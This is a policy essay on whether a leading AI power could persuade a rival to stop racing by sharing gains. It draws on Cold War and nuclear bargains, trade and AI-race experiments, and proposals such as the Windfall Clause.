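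Soviet archives show in unusual detail how Moscow weighed the Marshall Plan. According to *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky 1994), Molotov asked the economist Evgenii Varga to explain American motives. Varga replied that the United States was heading for a slump that would put ten million people out of work, and that it had to sell goods abroad on credit to make the slump less severe. By Grieco's reasoning, a large American gain should have counted against the offer, but Varga's analysis implied that it might help Moscow, because a lender that badly needed to lend could not insist on harsh terms. Molotov went to Paris with more than 100 officials to discuss the proposal, under instructions to find out how much aid there was and what conditions came with it. He also encouraged Poland and Czechoslovakia to take part.

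The talks failed over the conditions. Britain and France wanted a joint committee to examine each country's requests and fit them into one European plan. Molotov wanted each country to send Washington its own list. He had instructions to oppose any scheme that would hold back Eastern Europe's industry and keep it as a supplier of raw materials to the West. He also had instructions to object to the use of German resources until the four occupying powers had settled Soviet claims to reparations. When the British and French held firm, he denounced them for splitting Europe and left.

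On 7 July, Czechoslovakia still accepted an invitation to the next conference. Three days later, after Stalin had summoned its leaders to Moscow, it withdrew. Parrish and Narinsky conclude that the Soviet leaders feared their vulnerability to American economic power, particularly the loss of the friendly states between them and Germany. They could tolerate American profits but would not risk losing control of Eastern Europe. This fits Powell's view that a state's concern about a partner's gains depends on what the partner could do with them.

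The episode is a weaker test than it seems of whether money can win over a rival. The British and French foreign ministers each told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped the Soviets would refuse. They invited Molotov largely because the French government could not risk appearing to exclude him. American officials expected Soviet participation to cause endless haggling. Since the Soviet leaders apparently arrived undecided, a sincere offer with fewer conditions might have succeeded, at least for a time.

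The United States then spent about $13 billion over four years on European countries, most of which joined its military alliance, NATO. They took the money although the United States would remain far stronger than any of them. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known bargain that deliberately left some states stronger than others. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had already tested nuclear weapons and could keep them for the time being. All other members promised never to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear materials. The five nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on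 disarmament, with no deadline.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the main inducement. It recognises every member's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and obliges members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for such uses. It specifies no sum of money, reactor or supplier. The article offers technology rather than wealth, and a country that has learned to run reactors and handle nuclear fuel is closer to being able to build a bomb.

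Scholars disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a real exchange of technology for restraint. Stafford and Trager argue that it was in their working paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Other governments objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. Their objections mattered because American intelligence had judged several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade. Washington and Moscow began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968, after guarantees on sharing civilian technology were added. In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing technology works because the trailing state can still resume the race, and they use the treaty as their example.

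Swango (2014) rejects this account. He argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it had not committed to helping the states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share technology with some states outside the treaty. If a government could get a reactor without signing, it was not given the reactor in exchange for its signature. But Swango also records that non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies said they could not join "unless they received something in exchange for adhering".

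The promise of nuclear technology helped win consent to the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in the early years suppliers did not reserve their help for members. After India tested a device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, most major suppliers made assistance conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements. Gibbons (2020), whom Stafford and Trager cite, finds that the prospect of such assistance persuaded some states to join. In 2008 the main supplier countries loosened this condition by exempting India from their rules, although it had never signed the treaty.

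It is also unclear whether sharing civilian nuclear technology discouraged states from seeking weapons. Stafford and Trager acknowledge studies in which states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. One of these studies finds that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. But governments that did not want the bomb were the most likely to sign, so they might not have started one even without the treaty.

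Many of the states that could have built a bomb had another reason to sign. West Germany, Italy and Japan were under American protection, and a promise to defend them with nuclear weapons did more for their security than a reactor would. In the mid-1970s the United States warned South Korea that buying a French plant for extracting plutonium would put their alliance at risk, and South Korea dropped the purchase. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, credits security guarantees with easing the fears of states that the regime would otherwise have put at a disadvantage. States outside the alliances had a much weaker guarantee. In 1968 the Security Council welcomed a pledge by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to seek immediate action if a nuclear power attacked a member that had no nuclear weapons, but any of the three could veto that action.

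India did not think the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered enough. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and Indian diplomats failed to obtain a security guarantee they considered credible. They also called the treaty discriminatory because it restrained India and let China keep its arsenal. Pakistan said it would sign if India did. After India helped split Pakistan in two in the war of 1971, Pakistan's government began a weapons programme. Israel, which had larger hostile neighbours and no formal defence treaty, had already built a reactor with French help. Outsiders believe it had a usable weapon by the late 1960s, though Israel has never confirmed this. According to the historian Avner Cohen, the United States quietly stopped pressing Israel to sign in 1969, on condition that it neither tested nor announced a bomb.

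Each of the three states had a nearby enemy in mind, and Pakistan's later record is the clearest evidence on whether aid can make up for weakness against one. In 1981 the United States agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion in economic and military aid over six years, mainly to secure its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan took the money and continued its nuclear programme. When India carried out five nuclear tests in May 1998, President Bill Clinton offered that, if Pakistan did not test in response, it would receive aid and the fighter aircraft whose delivery Washington had blocked. Pakistan tested its own weapons seventeen days after India's first explosions. Accepting the offer would have made Pakistan richer but left it without a proven nuclear arsenal when India had one.

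The states that signed the NPT early were mostly allies of one superpower or the other, or countries with little prospect of building a bomb. Sweden, which had run a weapons programme, and Switzerland, which had considered one, were neutral but not rivals of the United States. China was a rival, and it stayed out until 1992 even though the treaty would have let it keep its weapons. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the two superpowers could agree on the treaty only because each could already destroy the other. On this view, the NPT is a good precedent for an AI race in which two states are level and want to stop others from joining them, but a poor one for a race in which a single leader asks its main rival to drop out.

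### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Moscow kept the launch codes, but Ukraine had physical custody of the weapons and a large missile industry, and might in time have gained full control of at least some of the warheads. The United States and Russia asked Ukraine to send all of them to Russia for dismantling and to join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, while Russia, the neighbour Ukraine had most reason to fear, would remain a nuclear superpower.

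The three presidents set out the terms in a statement they signed in Moscow in January 1994. Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian power stations to make up for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would pay Russia an initial $60 million towards the cost. In March 1994 Clinton promised Ukraine $700 million in aid, or about $13 per Ukrainian, half for dismantling weapons and half for the economy. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia added promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it.

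Ukraine had several reasons to accept. In 1990, before independence, its parliament had declared that the country would have no nuclear weapons, partly in reaction to the Chernobyl disaster. By 1993 inflation had passed 10,000 per cent, and the government needed Western money and Russian energy. The warheads were ageing, Ukraine could not maintain them alone, and keeping them would have left it isolated. Parliament still held out for a time, claiming ownership of the weapons and demanding compensation and firm security guarantees. American negotiators offered only "assurances", a word they chose to avoid implying that American troops would defend Ukraine.

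Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because no written promise could protect it from a stronger Russia. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. The material side of the bargain largely worked, since the fuel arrived and Western aid continued. The security side failed after twenty years, when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and declined to attend the consultations that Ukraine requested under the memorandum. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not fight, which the memorandum did not oblige them to do.

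Accepting the deal may not have been a mistake despite the invasion, since Ukraine could have faced Western sanctions or a Russian attack if it had tried to take control of the missiles in 1994. But the invasion does show that safety promises can still matter to a trailing state after the payments are no longer the issue. Most governments considering an AI bargain would know this history.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

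North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but refused inspections that could have settled doubts about how much plutonium it had made. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded spent reactor fuel with enough plutonium for several bombs, and the Pentagon drew up plans to strike its nuclear complex at Yongbyon. After former president Jimmy Carter visited North Korea, the United States and North Korea negotiated the Agreed Framework, which they signed in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and its plutonium plant, stop building two larger reactors, and eventually dismantle them all.

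In return, the United States would arrange for North Korea to receive two modern power reactors, of a type less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Planners later estimated that the reactors would cost about $4.6 billion, or more than $200 per North Korean, and South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of it. Washington also promised to move towards normal relations and to give formal assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea. The United States and its ally South Korea would remain far stronger than North Korea.

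North Korea's archives are closed, so its reasons for signing must largely be inferred. It had lost its Soviet patron, its economy was shrinking and it was short of energy. The agreement also removed an immediate risk of attack. North Korea could recover what it gave up more easily than Ukraine could recover its warheads. The spent fuel stayed in storage at Yongbyon under inspection, and the reactor there could start again within months. North Korea did not have to start dismantling anything until the first of the new reactors was complete.

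The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years. If North Korea had finished the two larger reactors, they could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But both sides fell behind on their other promises or broke them. Republicans hostile to the deal won control of Congress three weeks after the signing, oil deliveries often came late, and work on the new reactors promised in the deal slipped years behind schedule. North Korea secretly sought the means to enrich uranium, a second route to the bomb. When American officials confronted it in October 2002, the agreement quickly collapsed. The oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and began extracting plutonium from the stored fuel. It tested a bomb in 2006.

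Critics say North Korea took the benefits and cheated, while defenders say the United States abandoned a working freeze because of a programme that was still years from producing a weapon. In either case, the arrangement lasted while each side could still hurt the other by leaving. A change of majority in Congress could also disrupt the supply of benefits, and an American promise of yearly payments from AI would have the same weakness.

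### Safety technology for rivals

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding examines a different type of transfer, in which a nuclear state helps a rival manage its weapons and materials more safely. For example, the United States developed the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and, as Trager notes, shared it with the Soviet Union. A rogue officer on either side could have started a war that destroyed both countries, so a safer Soviet arsenal also protected Americans.

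Under Grieco's formula, even a state that cares a great deal about its relative position might agree to a deal if the shared danger is large enough. Suppose that preventing an accidental war is worth 100 to each side. The gains are equal, so *k* has no effect. A lock might also let the rival spread its weapons more widely without losing control of them, which could be worth another 20 to the rival. The state sharing the lock would then value the deal at 100 − 20*k*, and would still agree at any *k* below 5.

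Ding, however, mainly asks why such help sometimes fails to happen despite the common danger. He compares American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, and with China. In Hatz's summary, whether the help happens depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. A government can explain the idea of a simple lock without revealing much, but more complex systems require engineers from both countries to work closely together, and each side risks exposing its weapons secrets.

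The American experience with China shows how fragile this cooperation can be. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that after the political opening of the 1970s China was eager to learn and the United States was eager to work with it again, though the United States led in every part of the field. The cooperation came to include nuclear power and the safety and security of civilian facilities, and in 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. The danger of nuclear theft remained, but by July 2026 strategic competition had derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, and experts were keeping up an unofficial dialogue at the centre.

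This evidence tells us more about the leader than about the trailing state. No one asked the Soviet Union to give anything up in return for locks on its warheads, so its interest in them is little evidence of whether it would have accepted a weaker position. But the record suggests that an AI leader might share some AI safety techniques even with a rival that kept racing, if it could do so without revealing how its most capable systems worked.

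### What the rivals accepted

| Case | Main offer | Who would stay stronger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic technology; American disarmament at a later stage | United States, until the last stage | Soviet Union declined |
| Marshall Plan, 1947 | Aid of unstated size | United States | Soviet Union declined; Western Europe accepted |
| NPT, 1968 | Civilian nuclear technology; protection for allies | The five nuclear powers | Most states joined over time; India, Pakistan and Israel did not |
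| Ukraine, 1994 | $700 million, reactor fuel, security assurances | Russia and the United States | Ukraine accepted |
| North Korea, 1994 | Reactors worth about $4.6 billion, oil, security assurances | United States and South Korea | North Korea accepted; agreement collapsed in 2002 |

Offers of wealth alone never persuaded a direct rival in these cases. The Soviet Union was the only state able to compete with the United States for first place, and it turned down both offers. Ukraine and North Korea accepted offers that left an adversary stronger, but each also received security promises, and neither could hope to match that adversary. Refusing would also have left Ukraine isolated and in economic collapse, with weapons it could not fully use, and might have led to air strikes on North Korea. A trailing state with a strong economy and a good chance of catching up, as China may be in AI, has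 a much better alternative to accepting than either of them had.

However, nobody offered a rival a sum close to the scale people imagine for AI. Ukraine's $13 a head was too little to change its future, and Moscow broke off the Paris talks without knowing how much it was refusing. If advanced AI let a leading state double a trailing state's income, the trailing state's government might accept terms it would have rejected for a few billion dollars. The cases show that small or uncertain payments do not buy off a great-power rival, but they leave open whether a very large one could. Pakistan's refusal in 1998 gives some reason to doubt it, since its government was poor, had much to gain from Western aid and knew a test would bring sanctions.

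States also gave up different amounts of leverage. Members of the NPT can keep civilian nuclear industries and may leave with three months' notice if they judge that their supreme interests are at stake. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, according to Stafford and Trager, but only nine have them. North Korea kept its reactor and its spent fuel. Ukraine handed over every warhead, and Russia later broke its promises to Ukraine on a larger scale than any stronger state did in the other deals. The trailing state in an AI bargain would be closest to Ukraine if it dismantled its data centres and let its engineers emigrate, and closer to an NPT member if it kept an AI industry but did not build the most advanced systems.

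### Limits of the five cases

Five cases are too few to show what caused each decision, and they are not independent of one another. The United States helped make every offer. Stalin made both Soviet refusals within about a year, and a different leader might have chosen otherwise. The NPT also helped shape the two bargains of 1994, since Ukraine joined it as part of the deal and North Korea promised to remain a member.

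The choice of cases also affects the results. Governments rarely make offers they are sure a rival will reject, so offers that were considered but never made are missing. Adding Libya and Iran would strengthen the impression that promises to weaker states do not last. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 in return for an end to its isolation, and in 2011 NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions, and the United States withdrew from the deal three years later. South Africa, which dismantled six bombs of its own accord around 1990, shows that a state may disarm without any such promise once it no longer fears its neighbours.

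The records are also uneven. Parrish and Narinsky had Molotov's instructions and Varga's report but no record of the Politburo's deliberations. The written advice that reached Stalin came from officials who had reason to fear seeming too trusting of the West.

A country also loses less economically by giving up nuclear weapons than it might by giving up advanced AI. West Germany and Japan could give up the bomb and still become two of the richest countries in the world because warheads contribute almost nothing to an economy. A country that gave up the most advanced AI might lose much of its future growth along with its military strength. The leader's payments would have to replace that income before they could compensate for anything else.

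## Survey and laboratory experiments

Stalin had several reasons to turn down American offers in 1946 and 1947, and historians cannot rerun his decisions with one of them removed. Experimenters can vary one reason at a time, but their participants are usually ordinary people answering questions about imaginary bargains. The best-known experiments on relative gains are about trade, and their participants are Americans, whose country would probably make an offer to share AI wealth rather than receive one.

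### Allies, enemies and unequal trade deals

*Motivations for Choice* (Rousseau, 2002) examined whether people care as much about relative gains as neorealists assume. In one experiment, described in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022), Rousseau asked undergraduates at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement. It would bring small economic gains to the United States and major gains to Russia, China, Japan or Canada, with the country chosen at random. Respondents were more likely to support the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

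Fear of attack does not explain this pattern, since Japan was an American ally and Russia had the largest nuclear arsenal outside the United States. Respondents may have been thinking of commercial rivals instead, or they may have disliked trading with Japan and China on any terms. Yeung and Quek point out that the experiment varied the partner but not how much the partner gained.

Rousseau also found that people follow different rules. Some judged by equity, while others focused on relative gains when they stood to gain and on absolute gains when they stood to lose. If governments reason the same way, a trailing state that already regarded the AI race as lost might care only about how much of its loss a payment would cover, while one that still expected to rise would compare its prospects with the leader's.

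Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro (2001) varied the distribution of gains and whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and rich or poor. According to Yeung and Quek, a sizeable proportion of the American respondents thought like "intuitive neorealists" and were most in favour of restricting trade when the United States lost ground to a wealthy enemy. This fits Grieco's view that *k* is higher between adversaries.

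### When the partner's gain makes no difference

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, measured the attitudes of a nationally representative sample of 3,170 Americans in October 2013. In December they described a trade policy to 2,350 of them. One group read that the United States would gain jobs and its partner would lose them, another read the reverse, and a third read that both countries would gain jobs. Average support was 69 per cent higher when the United States gained than when it lost.

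How the partner fared had almost no effect on average support. On a four-point scale, support averaged 2.78 in one of the two groups where the United States gained and 2.74 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The American gain was the same in both groups, so someone who cared strongly about relative gains should have preferred the policy that hurt the partner.

A minority did prefer relative gains. Some had a strong "social dominance orientation", valuing hierarchy between groups over equality. Others already believed that trade creates jobs in one country by destroying them in another. Psychologists call the extreme form of this preference "Vladimir's choice", after a folk tale in which God offers a peasant any wish on condition that his neighbour receives double, and the peasant asks to lose an eye.

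Yeung and Quek suggest another reason why Mutz and Kim found no difference on average. Job losses abroad improve the American position, but they also make the respondent responsible for harming strangers. If some respondents liked the advantage and others disliked the harm, the two reactions could cancel out.

Mutz and Kim's respondents cared much more about who gained than about the total gain. In the most lopsided version of the policy, one American would lose a job and 1,000 people in the partner country would gain one, and only 22 per cent favoured it. Anyone who gave a foreigner's job even a hundredth of the weight of an American's should have favoured it, since the 1,000 jobs gained would then count as much as ten American jobs.

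### China as the rival

Yeung and Quek ran their own experiment in August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China. They recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them about import limits on either China or an unnamed "Country X". Some read that removing the limits would benefit the citizens of both countries, while others read that imposing limits would benefit Americans and hurt the foreigners. In each group, half also learned that the foreigners' gain or loss would be significantly larger than the Americans' gain. The table gives average support on a scale from 0 to 6.

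| Policy and partner | Without the extra information | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits on China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits on Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits on China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits on Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

When both countries gained, respondents wanted the United States to gain more. Support fell by 0.71 if China would gain more and by 0.29 if Country X would, though the smaller fall was not quite statistically significant. The larger fall for China is consistent with a higher *k* towards a rival, and the difference was greater among nationalists. But the overall difference of 0.42 has a standard error of about 0.26, calculated from the published figures, so it could be due to chance.

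Average support for the deal also stayed above 3, the midpoint of the scale, despite concern about China's larger gain. This result does not yield a value for *k*, because "significantly greater" could mean almost any amount. A respondent who imagined gains of 10 for Americans and 15 for the Chinese would need a *k* above 2 to refuse, while one who imagined 10 and 50 would refuse at any *k* above 0.25.

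When Americans gained at the foreigners' expense, support fell as the foreign loss grew, even though a larger loss improved America's relative position. Yeung and Quek infer that people dislike prospering by harming others, and that this offsets their wish to be ahead, even against China during a trade war. This gives some reason to think voters in a leading state would not insist on the widest possible lead. However, the respondents were judging import limits, and they might have been less generous if a smaller Chinese loss had also left China better armed.

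### What counts as a fair share

People may also reject an unequal bargain because they think it unfair, even if it doesn't threaten their security. Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun (2021) found that concern about fairness shapes preferences on trade. A guarantee against attack would not satisfy someone who refused a bargain because they thought it unfair.

People also disagree about what fairness requires. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) distinguishes equality (equal shares) from equity (shares in proportion to what each side has contributed or deserves). Americans who cared more about equality tended to support free trade and policies that increase joint gains, while those who cared more about equity tended to support protectionism and policies that maximise relative gains. These links remained after controlling for party and political ideology.

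If an AI bargain created 100 units of wealth and the leading state had developed four fifths of the technology behind it, the leader could claim 80 units on grounds of equity and the trailing state could claim 50 on grounds of equality. Both could be sincere, yet each could see the other's proposal as a sign of bad faith. A country may not have a single view of fairness either. *Fairness according to whom* argues that Black Americans have a distinct interpretation of political fairness, and that this affects their attitudes to international trade.

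A laboratory study suggests that a given gap may also seem smaller when the sums involved are larger. *Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics* (Mulford and Berejikian, 2002) reports two Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which the ratios between payoffs affected cooperation as much as the absolute differences did. For example, a player who can earn 15 by cheating and 10 by cooperating earns 50 per cent more by cheating. If both sums rise by 100, cheating still earns 5 more, but that is less than 5 per cent. Very large gains from AI might therefore make a fixed income gap easier to accept, though not a military gap.

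### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave once they are in a race. They analysed the choices of 338 players recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. About 44 per cent came from South Africa and 11 per cent from Poland. Each player acted as a company competing with one other to develop a technology.

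In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize.

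At the end of the race, a company that had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the experimental group. Companies that lost the race faced no such risk.

The table shows what each player could expect from a nine-round race if neither ever changed course. The figures follow from the rules and are not results of the experiment.

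| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 per cent, two players who trusted each other would do best if both stayed Safe. But a Safe player whose rival chose Unsafe would get almost nothing. Players often chose Unsafe in all three groups, including the one with the highest risk.

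Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to choose Unsafe more often, especially when the maximum risk was high, but the gambling task did not predict players' choices.

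The first prediction may have failed partly because raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent changes the size of the payoffs in the table but not their order. A player who simply wanted to avoid the worst outcome would therefore have faced much the same problem in both groups. At 10 per cent, which the researchers added later, always choosing Unsafe gives a higher payoff than always choosing Safe against either type of rival.

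### Being behind

After the hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that players made from the second round on. These exploratory results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because a researcher who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's choices. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by more than 80 per cent. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

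The evidence on position is more fragile, despite the study's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was only just statistically significant in a model that controlled for players' first choices, and was not significant in the same model without that control. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices in the model. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are only associations, because a player's position depends on both players' earlier choices.

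The rules could lead trailing players to choose Unsafe even if they cared nothing about rank. A player too far behind to catch up earns an extra 1.4 points from each Unsafe choice and risks nothing, because setbacks affect only winners and tied players. For a player well ahead in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one more Unsafe choice adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing over 100 points, an expected loss of more than 10 points. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that people care about relative gains.

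A real trailing state would not have this protection. An accident with a poorly tested AI system could harm both the state and its rival, whether or not the state was winning. Being behind might therefore make it less reckless than participants were in the experiment. But a state that thought defeat would leave it at the leader's mercy would have much more at stake than 100 points, and might accept almost any risk to avoid losing.

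The experiment also gave players no way out of the race. A closer test of the AI bargain would let the leading player offer part of the prize to the other player for choosing Safe until the end. This would show whether trailing players accept the offer, and whether they still accept it if the leader can later withhold payment.

### Language models as players

Researchers can rarely persuade ministers to play such games, and might be tempted to have AI systems play instead. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, tested seven large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, on the same race and on versions with three to five players.

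The researchers first checked whether the models understood the game. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of where the race stood or miscalculate the expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing how it had to label its answers, could alter its later choices even though the rules stayed the same. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often still responded differently to risk, to a rival's choices and to being behind. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory and do not treat the models as substitutes for human participants. The behavior of a simulated Chinese or American government could therefore reflect the choice of model and the wording of its instructions more than the country it represents.

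### From respondents to governments

Survey answers aren't binding, whereas a government that accepts an AI bargain may be unable to reverse it. None of these trade experiments told respondents that the other country would become able to disarm theirs. Governments also have intelligence services, expert advice and time to reconsider. Officials responsible for defence might worry more about their country's relative position than the public does, or they might know enough about trade to worry less, so it is unclear in which direction to adjust the survey results.

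Two studies come somewhat closer to the people who make such decisions. *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) reports an experiment with political and military leaders on relative status and the pull of sunk costs, the tendency to persist with a failing course because of what one has already spent on it. A government that had promised its citizens victory in AI and spent heavily on it might find a buyout hard to accept for both reasons. *Fair is Fair* (2015) combines a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars. It starts from the finding that some people care more than others about how their partners fare. If diplomats differ too, the choice of negotiators could affect whether two governments reach a deal.

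Polls that ask whether a country should lead in AI don't show what respondents would give up for that lead. The same person might also want strict safety rules and a fair share for poorer countries. A useful poll would ask about a specific tradeoff, such as whether people in China would accept second place in AI in return for a payment that raised average incomes by half. It would tell some respondents that China's nuclear deterrent would survive and others that it would not. Comparing the two groups' answers would show how much security people would give up for money.

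Public attitudes can still limit what leaders can promise. In a democracy, opposition parties could present a wealth transfer to a rival as money taken from citizens and given to an enemy. Seventy-eight per cent of Mutz and Kim's respondents opposed losing one American job in exchange for 1,000 foreign ones, which suggests how effective this attack could be. The government's best defence would be that the bargain made its own people better off, since the same respondents supported policies that brought American jobs whether or not the partner country also gained.

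Chinese ministers do not face competitive national elections, but they would presumably still want to avoid appearing to accept a subordinate place. They would also have to defend a bargain from which the United States gained more than China did. When Yeung and Quek told Americans that China would gain more than the United States from freer trade between the two countries, support for it fell by about 11 percentage points.

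## Proposals for sharing AI gains and their effect on relative power

The trade deals in these experiments offered a partner country jobs or income. A state that led in AI could offer a wider range of benefits, including a share of the profits, the use of its models, computing power, military protection and a say in what it builds next. Even if these were worth the same amount of money, they would leave a trailing state in very different positions relative to the leader.

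### The Windfall Clause

The best-known early proposal for sharing AI profits in cash is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2019. It asks AI companies to commit to giving away a meaningful part of any profits above a very high threshold. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that the threshold could be a sizeable fraction of the world's economic output. A company that promised half of its profits above 1 per cent of world output, and then made profits equal to 3 per cent, would give away 1 per cent of world output. By comparison, the United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of their national income on foreign aid, and only five of 31 exceeded that target in 2023.

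Companies would sign before anyone knew which of them, if any, would earn such profits, so signing would cost them little. Directors with a duty to shareholders might later resist paying the large sums promised unless the commitment was legally binding. OpenAI began with a similar arrangement, under which investors' returns above a cap would go to a non-profit. By January 2025, it was planning to abandon this model to attract investors, according to press reports that Dennis and colleagues cite.

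The Windfall Clause was meant to spread wealth, and it would do little on its own to end a race between states, because a company cannot promise that its government will restrain its armed forces. Dennis and colleagues describe how governments could collect and share the money themselves. A government could tax AI profits and increase its aid budget, pay into a global fund, or buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) considers taxes on the use of AI. It warns that countries with authority over the chips will be able to set the rates, and that other countries will fall behind unless the taxes also benefit them.

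In *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), Michel Justen asks what the United States could offer other states in return for joining a coalition on AI safety or giving up their own dangerous AI development. Dennis and colleagues think such an offer could keep a trailing state out of the race if that state believed the promise. They add that a dominant United States might conditionally share some benefits with competitors to reassure them that it would respect their basic interests.

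### What each offer would do to the trailing state's position

Dennis and colleagues divide the options for sharing AI gains into money, access to AI systems and the resources used to build them. Justen's list also includes security benefits and "seats at the table". The table sorts all five by their effect on the leading state's military advantage.

| Offer | Effect on the leader's lead | Could the leader take it back? |
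|---|---|---|
| Money | Small at first, larger as the sum grows | It could stop future payments |
| Access to models | Small if the models are old and monitored | Yes, if they run on its own servers |
| Computing power | Large if the recipient can train models | Cloud services yes, delivered chips hardly |
| Security guarantees | None if only a promise; large if the leader gives up a capability | A promise yes, a lost capability less easily |
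| Seats in decisions | None if advisory; large with a veto | Depends on who controls the systems |

Money is the most flexible of these. Recipients can spend it on AI or on something unrelated, so Dennis and colleagues think they may value it more than goods of the same price. A leader worried that a foreign government would spend the money on arms might prefer to pay its citizens directly, which Justen likens to an international basic income. But the government could tax those citizens, so some of the money could still reach the military budget.

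Access to AI models could make a country more productive without giving it the means to build its own. Justen suggests that the leading country could share systems one to three generations older than its best, or narrow ones for tasks such as health care. It could also monitor how the systems are used, slow them down or cut off access. Such access would be a change for China, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded from their chatbots as of January 2025. But because China is so close to the forefront, an American model several generations old might be worth little to it.

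Computing power can run existing AI models for businesses or train new ones. Dennis and colleagues warn that in some models of AI competition, sharing technology narrows the gap and encourages a trailing state to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. Giving a rival chips in exchange for leaving the race could therefore make it more likely to stay in.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how controls built into AI chips could help preserve a balance of power. The leading state could irreversibly install its models on other states' chips, for those states to use in private. Alternatively, each bloc could be able to disable much of the others' AI computing. States would probably seldom use this veto, but a trailing state could threaten to use it to make the leader slow down or share technology. Such controls would still need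 a great deal of research, and equal access to general-purpose AI would not prevent every dangerous shift in power.

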